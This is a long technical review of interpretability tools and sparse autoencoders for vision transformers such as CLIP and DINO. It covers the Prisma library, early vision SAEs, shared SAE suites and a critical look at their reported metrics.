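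**The attention viewer** shows how strongly each token attends to every other token, as a 50-by-50 square. Joseph found geometric patterns in the first layer, called the Corner Head, the Edges Head and the Modulus Head in the post. "Modulus" probably refers to the 7-by-7 grid, in which successive patches in a column are seven places apart in the sequence.

Joseph found these patterns striking because the flattened image has no explicit rows or columns. However, the model adds a learned position vector to each token before the first layer, and the heads can learn the layout from these vectors. The demonstration shows that some heads in this model respond to position, but it does not test how later layers use their output, for example by switching off the Corner Head.

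The viewer can show attention scores before the softmax or attention weights after it, and Joseph noted that the scores are sometimes easier to interpret by eye. Only the weights determine how much information moves, so a clear pattern in the scores may have little effect on the model.

**The cat-dog switch** is the only one of these demonstrations that tests causation. Using activation patching, Joseph found that changing the CLS token's entry in a single head (layer 11, head 4) switches the model's prediction from "tabby cat" to "Border Collie". The attention pattern suggests that the head collects information from the cat's ears and face. In a 12-layer model numbered from 0, layer 11 is the last layer, so the head's output passes through only one more MLP before classification.

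The result shows that the head can determine the model's answer for this picture, but this is less impressive if the two scores were already close. Suppose the model gives "tabby cat" 9.0 and "Border Collie" 8.8. A patch that lowers the first by 0.2 and raises the second by 0.1 is enough to reverse their order, and a 12-layer model has 144 heads to search for one with that effect. A stronger test would report the change in scores over many pictures. Joseph listed as open problems whether the head has the same effect on other images with both a cat and a dog, and what the full circuit is.

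### Models with one to four layers

Prisma also came with nine very small vision transformers. Yash Vadi trained eight of them on ImageNet, with one to four layers, each in a version with MLPs and a version with attention only. Praneet Suresh trained the ninth, which has three layers and larger patches. Vadi also trained a set on dSprites, a dataset of simple artificial shapes, where the task was to name the shape. The later README, ViT Prisma's *Vision Transformer (ViT) Prisma Library*, gives these accuracies for Vadi's models:

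| Layers | ImageNet, with MLPs | ImageNet, attention only | dSprites, with MLPs | dSprites, attention only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 11% | 53.5% | 45.9% |
| 2 | 23% | 16% | 99.6% | 68.5% |
| 3 | 28% | 17% | 100% | 77.4% |
| 4 | 33% | 17% | 100% | 99.1% |

Random guessing would score 0.1% on ImageNet and about 33% on the three shapes of dSprites. The four-layer ImageNet model with MLPs has the correct class among its top five guesses 56% of the time.

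The project called these models "ViT mice" because researchers can use them to study mechanisms in a smaller system, as biologists use mice. In a full ViT-Base model, any head can use the output of any head in an earlier layer, which makes 9,504 possible pairs. A two-layer model with 12 heads per layer has 144 possible pairs. A model with a single attention-only layer has none, and each head affects the answer directly.

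Researchers can also use the accuracies to choose what to study. On dSprites, adding a second layer to the model with MLPs raises accuracy from 53.5% to 99.6%, so the two-layer model probably does something useful that one layer can't do, or can't learn as easily. On ImageNet, attention-only models barely improve after the second layer, while models with MLPs keep improving. Many of the models come with checkpoints saved during training, so researchers can look for when an ability appears.

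Suresh's model uses patches 32 pixels wide so that its attention patterns are small enough for the browser-based viewer. The patterns of the 16-pixel models were too large to display easily. Suresh's model gets 22% on ImageNet, compared with 28% for the three-layer model with smaller patches.

A model that misclassifies two thirds of ImageNet may solve the task differently from an accurate one. The small "mice" models are therefore most useful for developing a hypothesis or checking a method. The researcher then has to repeat the test on a full-sized model.

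### From a small repository to 75 models

At launch, Prisma supported timm's standard vision transformers, TinyCLIP (a compressed version of CLIP), a video transformer and the project's own small models. Its roadmap still included support for three sizes of CLIP, documentation for every function and automated tests covering all of the code. It also listed a "renaissance" in multimodal mechanistic interpretability and a lively Discord server as signs of success.

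About nine months after the March release, the security company Snyk's page for *vit-prisma* listed nine contributors, one package maintainer, 179 GitHub stars, 31 open issues and three open pull requests. Someone had changed the code 18 days earlier. The project also used issues as its to-do list, so they weren't all faults. One was the roadmap's plan to add Flamingo, a model that combines images and text.

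By January 2025, the contributor who added CLIP's text encoder had also improved the evaluation of SAEs and extended the library to more models. They also used Prisma to study how a model's features change during adversarial attacks, which alter an image to mislead the model (*Open-Source Multimodal SAEs*). In a later forum post, *Bridging the VLM and mech interp communities for multimodal interpretability*, Joseph described Prisma's purpose as infrastructure for circuit research on vision and multimodal models, leading up to circuits made of SAE features. By the time Joseph and colleagues published their Prisma paper in 2025, the library covered more than 75 image and video models and included a collection of trained SAEs. The repository had also moved from Joseph's personal account to one under the project's name.

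Prisma's packaged version lagged behind its repository. A 2025 copy of Safety's page still listed version 0.1.4, from March 2024, as the latest release. The README recommended the package for stable code, but users had to install newer features from the repository. Snyk's figures are about two years old, so they don't show how many maintainers or open issues Prisma has in late 2026.

### Renaming a model or wrapping it

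HookedViT needs maintenance because someone has to write a conversion for each new family of models and check that the rebuilt model gives the same output as the original. NNsight avoids this work by leaving a PyTorch model as it is and wrapping every module in it, so that a researcher can read or replace the module's inputs and outputs (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024, *NNsight and NDIF*). David Bau, who earlier worked on Network Dissection, is one of its developers.

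An NNsight user writes an experiment inside a block of code called a tracing context. NNsight records the code as a graph and runs it together with the model when the block ends. In this graph, "getters" take values from the model and "setters" put altered values back. The user has to mark any value that should remain available afterwards. A setter cannot feed a value back to a point that the model has already passed, since this would create a loop.

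In an example from Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, setting three neurons in a language model makes it complete "The truth is the" with a word such as "lie". The intervention takes six lines with ordinary PyTorch hooks and three with NNsight. NNsight can also record the intervention as a graph and send it to a shared server where the model is already loaded. That helps with a model of 405 billion parameters, but matters much less for a ViT-Base, which fits on an ordinary laptop.

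The main attraction for vision researchers is that they do not have to wait for anyone to add their model, but they do have to understand its original code. To repeat the cat-dog experiment on a timm model, for instance, a researcher would need to find the input to the attention layer's output matrix and know that head 4 occupies positions 256 to 319 of its 768 numbers. The same value is at a different path in Hugging Face's code, so the researcher would have to change the experiment. With HookedViT, the researcher specifies `blocks.11.attn.hook_z` and head 4 in both cases.

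Fast attention code often computes the attention weights inside a single operation, where wrapping the modules gives no access to them. A library with its own implementation can compute the weights in separate steps and put a hook between those steps. HookedViT's hook functions also run immediately, so a user can print a value while debugging. In NNsight's deferred block, the values do not exist yet, although the library can check their shapes in advance.

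Reimplementing a model risks introducing small differences from the original. OpenAI's CLIP, for example, uses a fast approximation of the standard activation function in its MLPs. For an input of −2, the standard function gives about −0.046 and the approximation gives −0.064. A library that loads CLIP's weights but applies the standard function will still produce plausible results, so the mistake is easy to miss. Joseph was evidently aware of this risk, since the README for version 0.1.4 offered $5 to $20 to anyone who found a conceptual error, such as an incorrectly implemented transformer.

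Reimplementing models is no longer the preferred method in TransformerLens, the library whose design Prisma copied. In *TransformerLens 3.0*, Larson (2026) calls adding new models the "single biggest pain point" of the earlier versions. Each model took substantial work to add, any difference from the Hugging Face version could cause bugs, and support fell behind the models that people wanted to study. An earlier request on Manifund to fund the replacement also described repeated reimplementation and checking as a problem.

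TransformerLens 3.0, released on 17 April 2026, wraps the Hugging Face model in an adapter. The adapter records which of the model's modules correspond to standard parts such as attention and MLP layers, and gives them uniform hook names, as *TransformerBridge Model Structure* explains. Researchers can still use the common names, and maintainers write one adapter per architecture instead of reimplementing the model. Version 3.0 supported 48 architectures at release, compared with about two dozen model families when version 2.0 came out. The ones Larson names are mostly language models, but they include LLaVA, which combines an image encoder with a language model.

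The change also affects the model's activations. Earlier versions of TransformerLens adjusted a model's weights on loading, for example by merging some rescaling steps into neighbouring matrices. This simplified direct logit attribution and was meant to leave the model's predictions unchanged, but the activations could differ from those in the original model. The new version adjusts the weights only if the user asks (TransformerLens). Anyone who attaches a trained SAE needs to know whether it was trained on activations from adjusted or unadjusted weights, because it may reconstruct the other kind badly.

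Prisma uses TransformerLens's older hook names. TransformerLens now prefers `blocks.0.hook_in` to `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre` but still accepts the old name as an alias. Larson expects the aliases to last through version 3 but lists their removal as a possible change for version 4. If they are removed and Prisma keeps its names, researchers will no longer be able to use the same hook names for a language model and a vision transformer.

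## Who trained the first sparse autoencoders on vision transformers, and what did they share?

When Prisma launched in March 2024, it let researchers read and change a vision transformer's internal values at named points, but it had no trained sparse autoencoders to attach there. By the end of the year, four projects had trained some. Hugo Fry, a participant in the MATS research training programme, posted the first on 30 April. Gytis Daujotas released one in June and another in August. A group at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics in Germany published its paper in July, and researchers from Helmholtz Munich and KAIST in South Korea followed in December.

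Some of these dates vary slightly between sources. *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, by the December group (Lim, Choi and colleagues, 2024), dates Daujotas's posts to 21 June and 2 August. Daujotas gives 20 June for the first, and a podcast version gives 5 August for the second. The order of publication also does not show when the work began. The Max Planck group had downloaded its training images by December 2023, four months before Fry's post.

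### Fry's autoencoder

Fry adapted Joseph Bloom's code for language models to CLIP ViT-Large. Bloom advised on the project, and Sonia Joseph and Rob Graham of Prisma also gave feedback. Fry trained the SAE on the CLS token's residual stream in a late layer, expecting to find abstract concepts about the whole image there. The SAE has 65,536 features, or 64 for each of the 1,024 numbers in the residual stream vector. The training images came from ImageNet-1k, which has about a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

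One commenter was surprised that this worked with so little data, since researchers use about a thousand times as many examples for language models. Fry replied that it had worked with hardly any tuning. Some of the features were quite abstract. One responded to animals eating other animals, and another to scenes from the 1950s. A feature for Italy activated on Italian writing and on a photograph of a dog watermarked with a web address ending in ".it".

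On average, 26 features were active per image, and the reconstruction kept 86% of the variance, less than Fry had hoped. Every feature activated at least once over 524,288 images, so none was dead, but almost all were useless.

Fry found this by plotting how often each feature activated, how strongly, and on how many different classes. The last of these measures is label entropy. If p is the share of a feature's activation that comes from one class, then, summing over the classes,

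label entropy = −Σ p ln p

A feature that activates only on border terriers scores 0, while one that responds equally to 16 classes scores ln 16, about 2.8. A good feature can still score high. ImageNet has 118 classes of dog, so a good feature for dogs in general would respond to many of them.

Most of Fry's features, however, activated rarely, weakly and on apparently random images. Their encoder directions were also so similar that Fry regarded the cluster as a single feature repeated many times. In a smaller SAE with 16,384 features, one image activated 6,458 of them, although the average per image was still about 26. Fry suspected that ImageNet was too narrow to need such a large dictionary. Cutting the dictionary to a quarter of its size didn't remove the cluster, and Fry wanted to retrain on a much larger set of web images.

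The remaining features still seemed easier to interpret than CLIP's own neurons. Fry found that the images that most activated each neuron in the neighbouring MLP layer typically combined three or four unrelated things. About half of the useful SAE features were no closer to any single neuron's output direction than random vectors were, so a researcher who studied neurons one by one would probably have missed them.

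### The guessing game

Fry built a website, SAE Explorer, where visitors could browse the features and the images that activated them most. It included a game called "guess the input image", in which players saw which SAE features were active for a hidden image and tried to work out what the image showed.

Fry presented the game as an extra, but a commenter thought it should have been a main result because it was the only evidence of interpretability in the post that nobody could dismiss as cherry-picked. Anyone who searches 65,536 features can find a few dozen impressive ones for a gallery. In the game, the hidden image determines which features appear, so the player also sees any that make no sense. Fry agreed that the post should have featured the game more prominently.

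The game would be stronger evidence if Fry had published how often players guessed correctly, and how well they did with CLIP's neurons in place of the SAE features. It also can't show whether CLIP uses a feature to reach its answer, because playing doesn't change anything in the model.

### Why did the loss fall?

To measure how much information the SAE lost, Fry replaced the original CLS vector with the reconstruction, ran the rest of CLIP, and calculated CLIP's training loss on ImageNet photographs with captions made from their labels. The loss fell from 1.895 to 1.775, although a reconstruction that misses 14% of the variance should make it slightly worse. It had dropped below the original value within the first 40,000 training tokens, and Fry did not explain why in the post.

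A commenter suggested an explanation, and Fry agreed with it. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million image-caption pairs, which cover far more than ImageNet does, so CLIP's vectors contain information that is useful for the wider internet but not for telling ImageNet photographs apart. An SAE trained only on ImageNet learns the directions that matter there and leaves out much of the rest. Losing that information may help on ImageNet, because it was acting as noise.

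Lim and colleagues later repeated Fry's experiment and saw the loss fall by a similar amount, from 1.859 to 1.702. They also trained a version without the sparsity penalty. It used 17,571 features on average and copied the vectors almost perfectly, and the loss hardly changed (1.927 without the SAE and 1.926 with it). The improvement therefore depends on the SAE leaving something out, as the commenter's explanation requires. It is still unclear whether the narrowness of ImageNet is the reason. Training one SAE on ImageNet and another on web images, at the same sparsity, and comparing their effects on the same photographs could test this. Joseph and colleagues later reported that the loss also fell with Prisma's SAEs.

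When Lim and colleagues inserted their own SAE into a smaller CLIP model, the loss fell from 1.962 to 1.885, but so did accuracy on ImageNet, from 68.25% to 64.82%. A lower loss therefore doesn't mean that CLIP became better at classifying images.

Both can happen together because the loss heavily penalises confident mistakes. Suppose a model gives the correct label a probability of 95% on three photographs and 0.1% on a fourth. It gets three out of four right, but the fourth raises its average loss to about 1.77. A less confident model might give the correct label 80% on two photographs and 30% on the other two, where a wrong label gets a higher probability. It gets only two right, but its average loss is 0.71. Also, CLIP's training loss compares each image with the captions in the same batch, while the accuracy test uses all 1,000 classes.

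### From an edited embedding to a new picture

Daujotas (2024), in *Interpreting and Steering Features in Images*, wanted to see how a feature would affect a picture. Daujotas trained an SAE on 1.4 million ImageNet images, using embeddings from a larger open version of CLIP. Each embedding is the image encoder's final output, a vector of 1,280 numbers.

To edit a photograph, the user first turns it into an embedding with CLIP. The SAE identifies the features active in the embedding, and the user raises or lowers one of them with the same formula used for steering inside a model. Daujotas kept the part of the embedding that the SAE failed to reconstruct, because pictures lost some of their aesthetic quality without it.

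The edited embedding then goes to Kandinsky 2.2, an open diffusion model that can take a CLIP embedding in place of a written prompt. The embedding guides the model as it removes noise. If the user has raised a feature for "three of something" in a photograph of one cat, the result may be a picture of three cats. Kandinsky generates this picture from scratch, and an embedding of 1,280 numbers can't record every pixel of the original, so details such as the pattern on a sofa may change as well.

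Users could change the time of day, move the subject of one photograph into another, or combine hundreds of edits. To test the features more systematically, Daujotas applied each of 200 randomly chosen ones to the same plain template. A human reviewer judged that 88% of the resulting pictures clearly showed the intended change. The language model Gemini also labeled the features, and the reviewer rated 63% of a random sample of 200 labels as good or great.

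Random sampling makes these figures more convincing than hand-picked examples would be, but the edits were extreme. Daujotas set each feature to 7.5 times its highest activation in the data, and a commenter who tried the editing tool found that strong edits quickly pushed the model outside the range where it worked well. The test also depends on a second model, Kandinsky. No later layer of CLIP processes the edited embedding, so the pictures show how Kandinsky responds to a direction but little about how CLIP uses it.

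The June SAE had 163,840 features, of which only 35%, or about 58,000, ever activated. It explained 88% of the variance, but that figure is hard to interpret because Daujotas did not report L0. As another commenter pointed out, an SAE can explain nearly all the variance if it is allowed to use enough features, and the version that Lim and colleagues trained without a penalty did this. A third commenter relayed a remark by Gabriel Goh, who had led OpenAI's study of CLIP, that CLIP's neurons are already surprisingly sparse. Daujotas had not compared the SAE with those neurons.

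Daujotas (2024) trained the August version, described in *Case Study*, on 5 million images from LAION-2B, a collection of image-caption pairs from the web. This SAE had 81,920 features, half as many as the June version, and about 26% of them were dead. That left 60,620 working features, slightly more than in June. L0 was about 60 and explained variance was 65%. Daujotas thought the lower explained variance probably reflected the greater variety of web images, so it doesn't by itself show that the second SAE is worse.

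About 60 features were active per image, and several often seemed to represent the same thing, such as a cat, so changing them one at a time was tedious. Daujotas used k-means, a standard clustering method, to group active features with similar directions, and let the user adjust each group with a single control. The method uses as many groups as it can while giving each a minimum amount of activation, so a complicated picture tends to get more controls than a simple one.

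### A different route to the same method

The Max Planck researchers were working on concept bottleneck models, classifiers that first score an image on a list of named concepts and then use only those scores to choose a class. A user can see, for instance, that a model labeled an image "junkyard" because it detected corrosion and a tractor. Researchers had usually picked the concepts in advance, often by asking a language model which ones were relevant to each class, but CLIP might not be able to detect all of them.

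In *Discover-then-Name*, Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE on CLIP's output to find the concepts that CLIP already represents, and only then named them. Their training images came from CC3M, a set of roughly three million captioned pictures from the web. Most of their analysis uses a version of CLIP with a convolutional network, but they also trained SAEs for two vision transformers, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14.

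To name a feature with direction d, the method compares d with CLIP's text vectors for 20,000 common English words and picks the closest:

name = the word w with the highest cos(d, text vector of w)

The features' names depend on the word list. Two features were both named "bridge", though one represented arch bridges and the other suspension bridges. They got those more exact names once the researchers added them to the list. When the researchers removed "bridge" instead, the names became "prague" and "lisbon", two cities with well-known bridges of those kinds.

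Fry had also tried to match SAE features with CLIP's text encoder, but gave up after less than a day because it "did not work at all". The results probably differed because Rao and colleagues trained their SAE on CLIP's final output, which CLIP's training had aligned with text. Fry used the residual stream at an earlier point, where CLIP's training never compared the vectors with captions directly.

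Finally, Rao and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on the feature activations. They used the same SAE for four datasets, while most earlier methods needed a new list of concepts for each. With ViT-B/16, the classifier reached 79.5% on ImageNet. The best earlier concept bottleneck model in their comparison scored 79.3%, and a linear classifier using CLIP's raw output scored 80.2%. On Places365, a dataset of scenes, their classifier reached 55.1%, compared with 52.6% for the best earlier model.

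These scores show that the SAE kept most of the information needed for classification, but they provide little evidence about whether the names are right. To check the names, the researchers asked 22 people at their institute to rate 15 SAE features and nine of CLIP's own output units. Each question showed 12 images and a name. The SAE features received higher ratings for both consistency and naming, although features whose direction didn't closely match any word did poorly. The survey was small, but it included a comparison with CLIP's own units, which Daujotas's evaluation lacked.

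Rao and colleagues also tested how editing the concepts affects a classifier's accuracy. They used bird photographs in which every land bird in the training set appears on land and every water bird on water. They limited the classifier to five concepts per class, some about birds ("sparrow", "gull") and others about scenery ("forest", "beach"). Removing the scenery concepts raised overall accuracy from 82.8% to 89.4%. For water birds on land, which the classifier had never seen in training, accuracy rose from 57.5% to 71.3%. When they removed the bird concepts instead, overall accuracy fell to 60.8%. The classifier had been relying on both kinds of concept, and the names were good enough for a person to tell the two kinds apart.

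After publishing the post, Fry found Rao and colleagues' paper and added a note saying that the two projects had developed in parallel, with neither side aware of the other. Rao and colleagues also call Fry's work concurrent. Both projects started from Anthropic's 2023 paper on language SAEs, by Bricken and colleagues, and adapted open training code from different repositories.

### Features for individual patches

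An SAE that reads only the CLS token or the final embedding can detect a hen in a photograph but can't locate it. Lim and colleagues trained PatchSAE on all 197 tokens of CLIP ViT-B/16, again using ImageNet. It has 49,152 features and reads the residual stream near the end of the network. Marking the patches where a hen feature is active gives a rough outline of the hen. One feature activated on the written word "MILK", and others responded to both a word and pictures of the thing it names.

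The SAE that could locate concepts was less sparse. Its L0 was about 149, compared with 25 for an SAE the researchers trained on the same layer using only the CLS token.

They then used PatchSAE to study how CLIP adapts to new tasks. A method called MaPLe adds a small number of learned vectors to the inputs of the image and text encoders, and leaves CLIP's weights unchanged. It can improve accuracy a great deal, for either of two reasons. CLIP may start to detect concepts it previously missed, or it may detect the same concepts and connect them to the right classes. Because the weights stay the same, Lim and colleagues could apply one SAE before and after adaptation and compare the most active features for each class. These are four of the 11 datasets:

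| Dataset | Accuracy before and after | Prominent features per class, both times | Only before | Only after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food101 (dishes) | 84.85% → 87.26% | 11.24 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Flowers102 (flowers) | 56.32% → 88.07% | 10.81 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| DTD (textures) | 53.12% → 75.17% | 8.85 | 0.32 | 1.68 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 42.61% → 73.07% | 6.90 | 0.50 | 4.10 |

On the flower photographs, accuracy rose by almost 32 percentage points while the prominent features hardly changed. Lim and colleagues concluded that adaptation had mostly connected existing concepts to new classes. Accuracy on flower species absent from MaPLe's training data fell slightly, from 69.26% to 68.41%, as expected if CLIP had not become better at recognizing flowers in general. The clearest exception was EuroSAT, whose satellite images look very different from ordinary photographs. About four new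 features per class became prominent there after adaptation.

The comparison may miss some concepts that adaptation created. The SAE learned its dictionary from the original CLIP, so any new direction the dictionary lacks would end up in the reconstruction error and not in the counts. Lim and colleagues partly checked this by training another SAE on a version of CLIP that MaPLe had adapted to ImageNet. Both SAEs gave similar results when they removed features and measured the effect on classification. But adaptation had raised ImageNet accuracy by only about four points, so there was less change to find than in the flower or satellite data.

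### What other researchers could use

The four projects released quite different things:

| SAE | Trained weights | Code | Interactive website | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fry, April | No download announced | On GitHub, but not linked in the post | SAE Explorer | Easy access to the SAE itself |
| Daujotas, June | Yes | Notebook for trying an edit | Feature library and editing tool | L0 and training code |
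| Rao and colleagues, July | Yes, with feature names | Training, naming and plots | None announced | A permanent copy of the training images |
| Daujotas, August | Yes | None announced | Editing tool | Code for running the tool elsewhere |
| Lim and colleagues, December | Yes, with raw results | Yes | Browser with patch-level maps | Encoders other than CLIP |

The websites are harder to preserve than the weights and code because somebody has to maintain a server for each one. It is unclear which sites still run in late 2026. Hugging Face has a page for Daujotas's June weights, although the description is just one sentence and a link to the post.

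CC3M consists of captions and links to images hosted on other people's websites. Rao and colleagues warn in their repository that some links may have stopped working since they downloaded the data. Anyone who repeats the training will therefore probably have fewer images, though the published weights make retraining unnecessary for most purposes.

Fry's release was harder to reuse at first. Louka Ewington-Pitsos had to find the code and post the link in the comments. Another reader started to retrain the SAE and estimated it would take about a week.

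Samuel Stevens at Ohio State University built OSU NLP Group's *saev*, a package for training SAEs on vision transformers, from a copy of Fry's code. Of the package's 497 recorded changes, 102 are Fry's and 69 are Bloom's, from the original language-model version. Ewington-Pitsos and Goyal addressed the problem of the missing weights in *CLIP-Scope*, releasing eight SAEs for different layers of a CLIP model so that other researchers could experiment without training their own.

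## What do the shared suites contain, and how good are they?

In 2025, the Prisma team released the largest collection of trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for vision. It contains more than 80 SAEs and transcoders for two image encoders, CLIP ViT-B/32 and the Base-sized DINO. Other groups published smaller sets for other encoders, along with several ways of scoring the results. Some of the scores look excellent, but a few are hard to take at face value.

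### What Prisma released

Each Prisma SAE has 49,152 features, or 64 for each of the 768 numbers in a token's vector. The team trained each one for a single pass over ImageNet-1k. Some are ReLU SAEs and others are Top-K. There are versions for all tokens, for only the CLS token and for only the patch tokens.

Most of this information is in the file names. One on Hugging Face ends in `clip-b-32-sae-vanilla-x64-layer-10-hook_mlp_out-l1-1e-05`. "Vanilla" means the ReLU type, "x64" is the expansion factor, "layer-10-hook_mlp_out" is where to attach the SAE, and "l1-1e-05" is the penalty λ, 0.00001.

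In one pass over ImageNet's roughly 1.2 million training photographs, an all-token SAE for CLIP ViT-B/32 receives about 60 million vectors, at 50 tokens per photograph. A CLS-only SAE receives 1.2 million, or about 24 per feature. The eight SAEs in CLIP-Scope each received 1.2 billion tokens for 65,536 features, according to their announcement, *a suite of vision sparse autoencoders*. That is about 18,000 tokens per feature.

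A concept that appears in only a few ImageNet photographs has little chance of getting its own feature in a CLS-only Prisma SAE. Still, more data doesn't guarantee better features, and Fry had found interpretable ones with a CLS-only SAE trained on ImageNet.

### A recovery score of 103%

One of Prisma's main quality measures is cross-entropy recovered. *Line of Sight* (2025), a study of language models that accept images, uses the same measure under the name "loss recovered". It requires three runs of the model on the same images. One run is normal, one replaces the values at some layer with the SAE's reconstruction, and one sets them to zero. Then

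recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with SAE) / (loss with zeros − normal loss)

A score of 0% means the reconstruction is no better than zeros, and 100% means it does no harm. For the Top-K SAE on CLIP's CLS token at layer 11, Prisma's table gives these losses:

| Run | Cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|
| Normal | 6.7622 |
| With the SAE's reconstruction | 6.7578 |
| With zeros | 6.9086 |

The score is therefore 0.1508 / 0.1464, or 103%. The model apparently does slightly better with the SAE than without it.

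The normal loss in this table is oddly high. At 6.7622, it is barely below the 6.9078 (ln 1000) of a classifier that gives each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes the same probability. CLIP's loss corresponds to a typical probability of 0.116% for the correct class, compared with 0.1% for blind guessing. Yet CLIP is a good ImageNet classifier. The version with 16-pixel patches reached 68.25% accuracy in the tests by Lim and colleagues.

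The likely explanation is that the evaluation used CLIP's cosine similarities directly as scores. In normal use, CLIP first multiplies them by a learned factor of up to 100. Without that factor, even a perfect model would appear to be guessing. Cosine similarities lie between −1 and 1, so the best possible case is a correct caption at 1 and the other 999 at −1. The loss would then be

ln(1 + 999e⁻²) ≈ 4.91

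The run with zeros supports the same conclusion. If zeroing the CLS vector erases everything about the photograph, CLIP produces the same scores for every image. When those scores are close together, the average loss is about ln 1000 plus half their variance. The measured excess of 0.0008 therefore implies a standard deviation of 0.04, which is plausible for cosine similarities. If the similarities were multiplied by 100, the standard deviation would be 4 and the loss would be far above ln 1000.

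This is an inference from the published numbers, and the evaluation code would settle it. If it is right, the loss has a simple meaning. For small scores it is roughly

loss ≈ ln 1000 − (similarity of the correct caption − average similarity of all captions)

Without the SAE, the correct caption is about 0.146 more similar to the photograph than the average caption is. The SAE increases this lead by only 0.0044, which is the reported improvement.

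CLIP, however, classifies an image by choosing the label with the highest similarity, regardless of its lead over the average caption. Suppose that for the cat photograph the similarities are 0.280 for "tabby cat", 0.275 for "border collie" and 0.134 for a typical caption. If the reconstruction raises the cat to 0.285 and the collie to 0.290, the cat gains on the average caption and the unscaled loss falls, but CLIP now labels the photograph "border collie". Lim and colleagues saw loss and accuracy diverge when they inserted their own SAE. The 103% therefore doesn't show that the SAE improves CLIP, or even that it preserves CLIP's accuracy.

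Prisma's table for DINO has a normal loss of about 1.885, or a typical probability of 15% for the correct class. DINO has no captions, so its class scores must come from a classifier and don't need CLIP's scaling factor. These recovery scores are easier to interpret than CLIP's. For CLIP, a table of ordinary ImageNet accuracy with and without each SAE would be more useful. *Line of Sight* supplements its recovery scores by testing the altered models on question-answering benchmarks, where accuracy fell slightly.

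### Hundreds of active features per token

The second puzzle is how many features are active. Prisma's SAEs commonly have 500 to 2,000 active features per token (their L0). Joseph and colleagues report 300 to 700 for CLIP's patch tokens in their steering paper, compared with 20 to 50 for Joseph Bloom's SAEs on GPT-2.

These numbers matter because an SAE is supposed to make a vector easier to read. If 1,000 features are active, the SAE's description is longer than the original vector of 768 numbers.

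Patches may contain more information than words. A 32-pixel patch can show fur, an eye, a shadow and part of a sofa. Joseph and colleagues found that L0 is highest near the centre of the picture, where photographers usually place the subject, and that this pattern persists to the last layer. The CLS token starts out sparse and becomes much less sparse around layers 6 and 7, presumably as it collects information from the patches.

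But the PatchSAE that Lim and colleagues trained on another CLIP model, with the same number of features and the same training images, had an L0 of only about 149. Its patches were 16 pixels wide, a quarter of the area of Prisma's. There is no strong reason to expect the number of concepts to grow in proportion to patch area, but if it did, 149 would become about 600, which is within Prisma's range. The two groups also used different training settings.

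Unusually long vectors could also raise the average L0. Some of CLIP's patch tokens have very large values, and Joseph and colleagues connect them with the wide variation in L0. A ReLU feature activates when its reading exceeds a threshold, so a longer vector pointing in the same direction can activate more features. If 45 patches have 300 active features each and four have 5,000, the mean is 684 but the median is 300. Reporting both would show whether a few patches are raising the mean.

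The training settings probably matter at least as much. For a ReLU SAE, L0 depends on the penalty λ, and Joseph and colleagues tried values from 10⁻¹² to 1. They also trained Top-K SAEs on the same model with 64, 128 or 256 active features, so an SAE trained on CLIP doesn't have to use 500. It is more useful to compare how much variance the SAEs explain at the same L0. Otherwise, a difference between CLIP and GPT-2 may partly come from different choices of λ.

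If L0 is already an average per token, dividing it by the number of tokens in the image is a mistake. A 50-token text with an L0 of 30 has 1,500 activations in total, and a 50-token image with an L0 of 500 has 25,000. Dividing the image's L0 by 50 would give 10, which would wrongly make vision SAEs look as sparse as language SAEs.

It would also be useful for researchers to count directly how many different features are active in each image and text. Neighbouring patches of grass probably share many features, so a photograph with 25,000 activations may have far fewer distinct features.

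### An L0 that cannot be right

In its comparison with earlier SAEs, the Prisma paper lists an L0 of 122,631 for the SAE that Daujotas released in June 2024. L0 is the average number of features active on one image, so it can't exceed the number of features that ever activate. But Daujotas found only about 58,000 features that activated on at least one of 1.4 million ImageNet images. The two figures are therefore inconsistent, since the listed L0 is more than twice that count.

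Both numbers could be correct for the code that produced them. The dictionary has 163,840 features, so an L0 of 122,631 means that about three quarters of them were active on a typical input. This might happen if the SAE received vectors in a different form from those it was trained on.

Suppose, for example, that a feature's reading for an input is 0.4 and its learned offset is −0.5. The sum is −0.1, so ReLU sets it to zero. If the same input vector were twice as long, the reading would be 0.8 and the sum 0.3, so the feature would be active. Researchers often divide CLIP's output vectors by their length, and leaving out that line of code could change the input's length by much more than a factor of two. A different checkpoint, or a bias that one program subtracts and another doesn't, could have a similar effect. Readers can't tell from the published figures which of these happened.

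Scaling the inputs also changes the effect of λ during training. If every input is c times as long, the squared reconstruction error grows by a factor of c² but the sum of the activations grows only by a factor of c, so the same λ is effectively c times weaker. Prisma's λ of 0.00001 therefore can't be compared with another group's unless both report how they scaled their inputs.

*D-Scope* (2026) shows the effect of such choices on diffusion transformers, which generate images. At layer 2, subtracting the average vector from the inputs raised L0 from 51.0 to 111.4 for one type of SAE but lowered it from 92.7 to 67.3 for an SAE with the ordinary sparsity penalty. Explained variance hardly changed in either case, so a user who loaded the wrong version could not have detected the mistake from that metric.

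A download page for an SAE should therefore give the exact model checkpoint, the hook, the tokens used, the image preprocessing, and any centring or rescaling of the vectors. A test image with its expected L0 would help even more, because a user could then find a mismatch in a minute. Details are easy to get wrong. The CLIP-Scope announcement gives an expansion factor of 16 for 65,536 features, but the residual stream of a ViT-Large model has 1,024 dimensions, so the factor is 64.

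### Steering CLIP with the features

Good reconstruction doesn't show that single features are useful for changing the model. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph and colleagues tested whether they are by setting one feature at a time to a high value and using a list of 5,000 words as CLIP's possible answers.

Their steerability score squares the changes in probability, so it is high when a feature affects only a few words. If a feature moves all the probability evenly onto n words, its score is 1/n. A feature that makes CLIP answer "dragon" for every photograph scores 1, and one that spreads the probability evenly over ten words scores 0.1, the threshold for calling a feature steerable.

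A sample of 12,000 features from layer 11 contained 1,322 (11%) that passed the threshold. About 100 were perfectly steerable and sent all the probability to one concept. The share that passed was typically 10% to 15% in CLIP's deeper layers. The remaining features may still be useful, since some may represent things missing from the word list.

The score also doesn't measure whether the words belong together. A feature for "apache" raised "aircraft", "aviation" and "rescue", which fit the helicopter. A feature that raised "carrot" and "organization" equally would score 0.5, although a person would find it incoherent.

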